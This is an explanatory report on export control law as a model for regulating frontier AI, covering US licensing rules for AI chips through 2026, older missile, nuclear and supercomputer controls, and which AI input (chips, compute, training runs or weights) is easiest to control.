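# Export Control Law as a Model for Regulating Frontier AI Before Harm Occurs

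## How export control law acts before harm occurs

Export control law requires companies, universities and private individuals to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. Most of it concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Examples include machine tools, pathogens, navigation equipment, encryption software and, in the United States since October 2022, the advanced chips that developers use to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

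Exporting a controlled item without the required licence is unlawful at the moment of transfer, whether or not harm follows. If a firm ships a controlled chip to Shanghai without the licence it needs, the firm has broken the law even if the chip sits in its box for a year. If the firm lawfully ships the same chip to Munich and someone there later uses it in a cyberattack that the firm had no reason to expect, the firm has not violated export control law, though a civil court might still find it liable. Liability law and most criminal law, by contrast, usually apply only after harm has occurred. A person who sues over a defective product has to show an injury and trace it to the maker, and a prosecutor cannot charge murder without a death. There are exceptions, since attempt and conspiracy are crimes and a court can sometimes order a halt to a threatened wrong.

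The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the American rules, applied this logic in November 2026. It declared that an existing licence requirement had always covered chips bought on behalf of Chinese companies, including chips in a foreign data centre whose main remote user was Chinese. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advised companies to disclose any violations voluntarily. Lacking the licence was itself the violation, so BIS did not have to show that anyone had used the chips for a weapon or an attack.

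The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest where a later remedy would be worth little. A foreign army will not pay damages to the people it injures, a bankrupt firm cannot pay them, and no court can recover a design once a hostile government has copied it. However, a licence requirement also covers many transfers that would have been harmless, and much of export control exists to reduce that burden. Penalties still come only after a breach, so prevention depends on exporters applying for a licence before they make a transfer.

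### The laws and the institutions

The American statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. ECRA lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports and require licences. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the treatment of chips for China, took effect on the day it was published.

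The European Union's counterpart is Regulation 2021/821, which sets one list of dual-use items for the whole Union and leaves most licensing decisions to the member states. The American and European lists draw on four multilateral regimes, which are informal groups of governments that agree on what to control. Each government then writes the controls into its own law, and the regimes themselves neither issue licences nor punish anyone. The Wassenaar Arrangement, successor to the Cold War embargo committee CoCom, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and the Australia Group covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.

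### The parts of a control

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, five kinds of fact determine an exporter's duties: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. This arrangement dates from the 1990s, when a proposal in the Federal Register (1995) gathered licence requirements scattered through the regulations into ten general prohibitions and set them out as steps for the exporter to follow.

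Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the item. The Commerce Control List is the catalogue of goods, software and technology controlled under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives the category and whose letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Items subject to the EAR that have no entry of their own fall into a residual class, EAR99. According to guidance from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the list does not require a licence for EAR99 items, but an embargo, a sanction, the recipient or the end use may.

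Most entries contain a technical parameter, a measurable property that separates dangerous versions of an item from ordinary ones. The strictest category of the missile regime includes rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. For AI chips, the main parameter is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed weighted by the bit length of the chip's operations.

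Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. Each entry on the list gives a reason for control, and a country chart shows where that reason applies. BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups so that a rule can cover many at once. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security and missile concerns. Group D:5 contains countries under a United States arms embargo. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats TechCrunch's count of 22 countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

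Some recipients and uses require a licence even when the destination does not. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about the recipient's purpose or identity, and it can apply to items that fall below every listed parameter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Steps regarding the ten general prohibitions* describes the first three prohibitions as product controls "shaped and limited by parameters" and the other seven as prohibitions on activities. An end-use control can also apply after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises a rule BIS issued that November, under which a foreign data centre that already holds its chips needs authorisation if it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

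If these facts mean that a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments. Applicants know the review policy in advance. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the licence unless something in the application counts against it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant shows why it should approve. In a case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. The policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect to be refused.

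A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence, but the exporter has to check that the shipment meets the exception's conditions. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes two exceptions for chips that stay below a performance ceiling and do not go into data centres. Exporters shipping to China and the rest of Country Group D:5 had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer. Those shipping to D:1 and D:4 countries did not have to notify BIS, but they needed a written purchase order.

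### Reaching past the border and past the list

The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague on a work visa.

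The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover an item made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, that never passes through the country. The item is covered if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made with equipment that is. The chip controls would have little effect without this rule, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. When BIS revised the chip rules in November 2026, it kept the advanced computing version of the rule worldwide in scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

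BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for specified transactions by sending it an is-informed letter, even if no published rule requires one. BIS does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before public restrictions followed.

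That article discusses a much broader order. In June 2026 the United States government directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend access to its two most advanced models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, and Just Security could identify ECRA only as the most likely authority. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

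### Model weights, training and inference

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns text, images, code or other output. Its design, called the architecture, determines which operations it performs and in what order. Before training, a model produces nonsense. Developers train it by feeding it very large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called model weights, to reduce the difference. Training the most capable models takes thousands of advanced chips running together.

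Inference is the use of a finished model. A user submits a question, the chips run the calculation with the weights unchanged, and the model produces an answer. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives only the answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. But the weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone who obtains them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or consent.

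The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, treated the chips needed for training and the resulting weights as the two things worth controlling. BIS reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train. The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, deleting that entry. As of December 2026, the list has an entry for AI chips but none written specifically for model weights.

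### One chip, three destinations

Suppose that in December 2026 an American exporter wants to send Nvidia H200 data-centre chips to one buyer each in Germany, Malaysia and China. Each buyer is a locally owned data-centre company that is not on any list of restricted parties, and the German and Malaysian buyers have no Chinese customers.

The first steps give the same answers for all three, but the later steps do not. The chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes as covering advanced chips above set levels of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TechCrunch estimates that 750 chips of this class total 12 million TPP, or about 16,000 each.

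| The exporter's question | Germany | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip on the control list and above the parameter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the destination require a licence? | No | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Yes |
| Does the end user or end use require one? | No | No | Yes, because the buyer has its headquarters in China |
| Does an exception or exclusion remove the requirement? | None needed | No, though one exists for buyers with American headquarters | No |
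| What review policy applies? | None, as there is no application | Case by case | Case by case with the required certifications, otherwise a presumption of denial |

BIS did not require a licence to export chips to Germany in 2023, as the list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) shows. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for every destination in the world. Because that rule was rescinded, an exporter can ship chips to a German buyer without applying for a licence.

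On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to other countries. According to Legal 500, such requirements now cover about 45 countries, up from about 40. BIS will consider whether a sale runs against national security or foreign policy interests. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, it will also weigh how well the destination country's export controls work and how far its authorities cooperate on enforcement, so the decision depends on more than the buyer's record. An exporter sending the same chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia would need no licence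 but would have to file reports.

The licence requirement for China is old, but the policy for reviewing applications changed in January 2026. The revision allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the shipment. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must list any who are located in China or seven other places, or who have a parent company there. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. Applications to ship identical chips directly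 from a factory in Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

The buyer's ownership can change these answers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that exporting advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary requires a licence wherever the subsidiary operates. If the German buyer had a parent in Beijing, the exporter would have to apply for a licence, and under the January text the application would face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore get a more favourable review for an H200 delivered to Shanghai than for one delivered to its subsidiary in Frankfurt. Since November, exporters have also needed a licence to sell chips to a German-owned data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing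 power.

### What the laws protect

Export controls serve national security and foreign policy. ECRA directs BIS towards technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", and it also treats American technological leadership as a security interest in its own right. Export controls protect public safety where it coincides with those aims. For example, one danger BIS named in the AI Diffusion Rule was a model that gives non-experts enough protocols and troubleshooting help to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a weapon could endanger people in any country, whoever made it. The rule's preamble also quoted a presidential memorandum's warning that AI could cause harm without any malicious intent if its safeguards were poor.

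Other parts of the chip rules have little to do with safety in that sense. The conditions on H200 sales protect American customers' place in the queue and keep China's supply below America's, but they do not make any model trained on the chips less dangerous. In the November rule, BIS listed import restrictions, an instrument of trade policy, among the measures it might take against countries that tolerate evasion. It also exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products and posts to users, because it judged them a smaller threat to national security, without considering whether they harm their users.

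An American company that trains a hazardous model in Ohio, with American staff and for American customers, exports nothing, so the EAR do not require a licence for the work.

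## Choosing the item to control

A government that wants to put frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) under export control must first decide what item to list. Developers combine chips, data, algorithms and skilled work to produce a file of weights. The government could try to control any of these, but some controls would be far easier to enforce than others.

An item is easier to control when few companies supply it, because officials have fewer sellers to watch. It also helps if the item is bulky, since someone has to ship it and find a building for it. If the item comes in countable units, an inspector can compare the number a buyer received with the number still on site. The item should also be slow to copy, so that a licence to export one unit does not let the recipient make a thousand. These features determine whether a government can enforce a control. For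 the control to prevent much harm, the item also needs a measurable property that rises with the danger and can serve as the control's technical parameter.

### How older regimes chose

The G7 governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 and chose range and payload as its main parameters. They set the thresholds for its strictest category, a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms, with nuclear war in mind. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) cites a Canadian government explanation that they chose 500 kilograms because a country's first nuclear warheads would probably be crude and heavy. The range matched the distances in most regions where governments feared nuclear missile use, and it also seemed a workable line for export controls.

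A seller can understate what a missile can do, so the definitions use its maximum capability. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the farthest a system can fly with full tanks, on its best trajectory and in still air, regardless of limits imposed by its operators or data links. Governments must also account for the ability to trade payload for range. A rocket advertised as carrying 400 kilograms over 400 kilometres may be able to carry 500 kilograms over 300.

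Range and payload are a good measure of the danger from an early nuclear missile, but a poor one for chemical and biological attack. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook entry hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that chemical and biological weapons have no large minimum weight. A less strict category therefore covers missiles with a 300-kilometre range whatever their payload. According to the MTCR, governments should also apply a strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if they judge that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

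The same parameters catch large drones, which armed forces increasingly use in place of crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* reports that the United States loosened its policy in 2020 for some drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* repeats a Reuters report that the 2025 change would open the way to selling more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration made the 2020 change to speed up sales, so commercial interest as well as an ageing parameter explains the exceptions. Even a sensible parameter does not guarantee success, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute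 (SIPRI, 2022) found that missiles of various ranges and payloads had spread since the regime began.

Nuclear controls are most closely tied to harm when they cover the material itself. Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and uranium becomes more useful for a weapon as its share of the isotope uranium-235 rises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* apply safeguards and export controls to a "trigger list" of nuclear items. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* cover a separate list of dual-use items that "could make a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive activity.

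Export controls on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, extend to individual parts. CustomsMobile's copy of the American nuclear export rules lists the disc-shaped caps that close the ends of a centrifuge's rotor tube. The listed caps are between 75 and 650 millimetres in diameter and made of a material that is very strong for its weight, such as maraging steel (a high-strength alloy) with a tensile strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals. A weaker rotor would tear itself apart. Parts that meet this specification can therefore be used to enrich uranium, but the buyer's purpose remains unknown because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

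The Australia Group has a harder problem because the most dangerous items it lists can multiply. It lists pathogens by name, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. This works well for known diseases but can miss a new or altered organism. Quantity is almost useless as a parameter because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. Some listed pathogens also occur in nature, where no exporter controls them. The group lists some equipment by capacity, such as sealed fermenters, the tanks in which laboratories grow microbes, of 20 litres or more. Volume is only loosely related to harm, since vaccine makers use the same tanks and several small tanks can replace a large one.

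### The argument for controlling computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power, or compute, is the input to AI that governments can control most easily. They describe it as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because the chips that train a frontier model need very large buildings with their own power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once someone publishes them. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their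 speed, memory and bandwidth.

The AI chip supply chain depends on unusually few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this concentration with nuclear trade. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield's assessment is not independent of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, because he was also a lead author of that paper.

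Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them the way they might detect uranium. A capable model also has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

Sastry and colleagues concede that control over compute weakens with time. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and each dollar buys more operations every year. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many smaller data centres, which would make the run harder to find. They answer that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as larger training runs produce better models. If they are right, a chip control delays the spread of a given capability without preventing it, and governments have to use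 the delay to prepare. Belfield makes the same assumption about scaling and accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if it proved wrong.

Small specialised models are a more immediate gap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exceeded human performance after fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A control aimed at large clusters would not reach a dangerous model of that size. Even when officials find a large data centre, they cannot tell from outside which models it holds, and making its owner report on customers would threaten the customers' privacy. Cutting off a country's supply of computing hardware also encourages smuggling and, in the long run, a rival supply chain.

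Even with these concessions, compute is easier to control than data and algorithms. However, Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive method behind today's large models, biases their analysis towards the importance of compute.

### Five candidates in AI

A drafter could control the chips, the rental of computing power, the training run, the finished weights or the know-how behind them.

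| Candidate | Few suppliers | Physical bulk | Countable units | Slow copying | Measurable property that tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, in the numbers needed for training | Yes | Yes, because copying one takes a chip factory | Partly: speed limits what the owner could train |
| Rented computing | Fairly few large providers | Only the provider's data centre | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes, because a busy chip cannot serve another customer | Partly: the amount rented, but not its purpose |
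| Training run | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, in operations | Yes, but repeating a run gets cheaper each year | Partly: total operations tend to rise with capability |
| Weights | Yes, until someone releases or steals them | No | Poorly, because copies leave no trace | No | Not from the file alone; it takes tests or training records |
| Know-how | No | No | No | Papers copy instantly, skills slowly | No |

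Chips are the best item to control because nobody can copy one without an advanced factory. But a chip is small enough to smuggle, and an exporter cannot take it back if the buyer's plans change. Rented computing is easier to control after the deal is done because the provider can cut off a customer at any time, but only if the provider knows who the customer is and the law allows regulators to require a license for remote use.

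The training run is more directly tied to the danger than the chips are, because its total operations describe one particular model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate this total before the run begins and that a cloud provider can verify it, though it describes the total as an imperfect proxy for risk. Export law is hard to apply to a run because a run is an activity, and nothing crosses a border if it stays inside one country.

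Know-how is the weakest candidate for control. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers' unwritten skills spread more slowly than published papers, and the deemed export rule already covers some conversations between colleagues. But a general control on expertise would have to restrict where people work and whom they talk to, and nobody has a good measure of how dangerous one researcher's knowledge is.

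Weights are the closest of the five items to the eventual harm, because whoever has them can run the model. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low for detectability and quantifiability, medium for excludability, and high for concentration of supply. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the high rating for concentration holds only while a few developers keep their weights private.

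### Why a border check cannot stop weights

Consider a model with one trillion individual weights, or parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes of storage, the file size is:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about two terabytes.

A drive large enough to hold the two-terabyte file fits in a pocket and looks like any other drive. The file can also be sent over a network. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries one billion bits a second can send the whole file in about four and a half hours, and one ten times faster can send it in less than half an hour. Developers can often shrink the file to about 500 gigabytes by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

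Customs officers cannot inspect a file sent abroad by cable, and an encrypted copy of the weights looks like other encrypted data. The 20,000-chip cluster, by contrast, would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, which someone has to buy, ship, house and supply with power. The owner would notice if the servers were stolen, but might not notice if the weights were copied, because the original file would still be there.

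The nuclear precedent offers little reassurance about the spread of model weights. Sastry and colleagues note that governments could tolerate some spread of information about bomb design because a design is not enough without the fissile material. Model weights, however, are the product of training, which is the expensive step. A recipient needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run one copy of a large model, far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Pathogens are a closer comparison because a single sample can also become a large supply, although growing a pathogen takes a laboratory and copying weights takes only a computer.

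A licence requirement for weights can still deter developers from deliberately selling or transferring them, because only a few companies train frontier models, officials know who they are, and each has a great deal to lose by breaking the law. But the requirement will not deter a thief, and it cannot stop a copy from leaving the developer's systems or recover one afterwards, so its effectiveness depends on the developer's own security.

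### Most transfers would be harmless

AI is a general-purpose technology, so hospitals, banks and universities can use the same chips and models as a weapons programme. If five buyers in every thousand intend serious harm, a licence requirement burdens 995 harmless buyers in order to stop five, and an official cannot identify those five from the item itself. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this, writing that governments aim chip controls at whole countries and organisations because they cannot reliably monitor what buyers do with the chips. Such controls can block beneficial scientific research, including some that would have helped the country imposing them.

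However, governments have long controlled goods with mostly harmless uses. The MTCR list includes digital computers, machines for balancing rotating parts and flow-forming machines, which shape metal, all of which have many civilian uses in factories and laboratories. Some entries cover anything "capable of" a listed use, even if nobody designed it for missiles. Other regimes control machine tools, which can cut parts for cars as well as for centrifuges. Governments limit the burden by setting high technical thresholds. For machine tools, these depend largely on how accurately the tool cuts and how many axes it can move at once, so an ordinary workshop lathe needs no licence.

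A high technical threshold can likewise keep a control on chips narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A control limited to them would not cover the chips in phones, laptops and cars. However, the estimate does not measure what share of AI-chip buyers are dangerous, and most of them are presumably not.

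The comparison with machine tools counters the claim that export control cannot work for a general-purpose technology, but it does not show that the burden of control is justified. That depends on how bad the rare harm would be and whether a remedy afterward would do any good. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve compute controls for risks such as catastrophes and threats to national security.

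The comparison is also weaker for weights than for chips. A toolmaker can sell most customers a less accurate machine that meets their needs, but an AI developer cannot so easily sell a model without its dangerous abilities, because the same knowledge of biology or software has both good and bad uses. Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did so for Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released, with one chip and $200.

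Even for chips, a performance limit that separates dangerous products from ordinary ones will soon stop doing so, because ordinary products become faster and more of them exceed it. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their limits at least once a year.

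## Writing a technical parameter for chips

The United States restricted exports of supercomputers for decades before it restricted exports of AI chips. Engineers use supercomputers to design submarines and aircraft, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions, while universities and weather forecasters use similar machines. Officials needed a number that would separate the computers worth controlling from the rest, even as computers grew faster every year.

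### Operations per second

In the 1990s, American export law rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was the number of calculations a computer's processors could complete in a second if they never waited for data. Calculations on shorter numbers counted for less, so a 64-bit calculation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. Manufacturers could work out the rating from a machine's design, so they knew before a sale whether they needed a licence.

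The threshold depended on the destination. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the thresholds for that tier. Exporters needed a licence at 2,000 MTOPS or more if the buyer might be military, and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. In 1997 Congress wrote the 2,000 figure into a statute, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*. The President could change the figure but had to justify each change to Congress.

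Presidents raised the threshold repeatedly. In August 2000 a single threshold of 28,000 MTOPS replaced the separate military and civilian levels. By the end of 2001 it had reached 85,000, and in January 2002 the President raised it to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

The government raised these limits as the market changed. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so one ordinary chip exceeded the 1996 military threshold. The government expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and it set the new limit slightly higher. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that the administration had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on any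 military use. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the department's military computing needs.

A threshold chosen in this way is a poor guide to danger. The law required the President to address every militarily significant use of computers at the new level. His August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

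The market evidence was also weak. The administration justified the 190,000 threshold by predicting that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed in early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but thought them unimportant, because buyers could get the same computing power by linking smaller machines.

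### Clusters of ordinary processors

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. The MTOPS threshold applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could import many small machines without a licence and then connect them. Eight machines of 4,000 MTOPS each total 32,000 by simple addition, which exceeds the August 2000 limit. GAO called the control system ineffective. It reported that clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and it printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

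Adding up the processors' ratings exaggerates what a cluster can do, because the processors spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, its operators have to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match purpose-built supercomputers, contradicting the State Department's position. The two views are easier to reconcile when the computer's use is considered, because a cluster loses little performance on a problem that splits into nearly independent pieces but a lot on one whose pieces must constantly exchange results.

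MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or moved data between its parts. In 1997, specialists from government, industry and universities had found that real systems' performance could differ from their ratings by a factor of two.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law as Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

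APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × peak 64-bit speed in trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. BIS chose these weights because vector supercomputers got more useful work out of each theoretical operation. The new threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, while a machine made of ordinary processors reached it at 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 trillion. The formula therefore restricted specially built machines, which few companies made, most tightly and left much of what buyers could assemble themselves uncontrolled. BIS acknowledged that it took account of Chinese clusters already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers when it set the threshold.

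GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of why the government chose 0.75 over the other levels it assessed. Twenty-eight of the 29 computers for which the Commerce Department had issued licences since 2002 would no longer need one. Commerce and Defense replied that they had compared the list of 500 with the government's test results and found the two consistent.

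BIS rejected more elaborate formulas that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. It also stopped counting calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, because counting them had overstated ordinary computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. Excluding them was reasonable for simulating explosions. But AI developers later found that neural networks need little numerical precision, and they now train and run their models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. APP doesn't count those calculations, so it is nearly useless for identifying an AI chip.

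### The October 2022 parameters

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a separate control for AI chips, ECCN 3A090. The control covered only chips that met two thresholds. A chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second threshold made technical sense because the chips in a large training run must keep passing results to one another.

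Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on speed and had a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence for China. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. The entry covered neither chip because it applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by reducing whichever property customers would miss least. Engineers can partly make up for a slower connection by rearranging a training run so that the chips exchange less data, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

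### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original parameters with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The bandwidth condition disappeared, and the speed measure became total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

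A multiply-accumulate operation, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers usually do in their specifications. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score at any of them is used. The definition excludes the higher speeds, sometimes advertised by manufacturers, that depend on skipping zeros in the data.

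For the A100, Nvidia gives a 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

A limit on the speed of each chip would have repeated the mistake of the MTOPS controls, since a buyer could have combined many smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies

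A die is a single piece of silicon, and its area counts only if it uses a modern transistor design. If a manufacturer split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its performance density would still be about 6.0 (4,992 ÷ 826).

Paragraph .a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. It therefore includes the divided A100. Paragraph .b covers weaker data-centre chips that meet either of two tests. The first requires a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. The second requires a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. These thresholds date from October 2023, and BIS has since amended the entry in other respects.

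The table applies them to four Nvidia chips. The speed and memory figures for the H200 come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl. The other figures are Nvidia's published specifications or, for the H20, widely reported ones.

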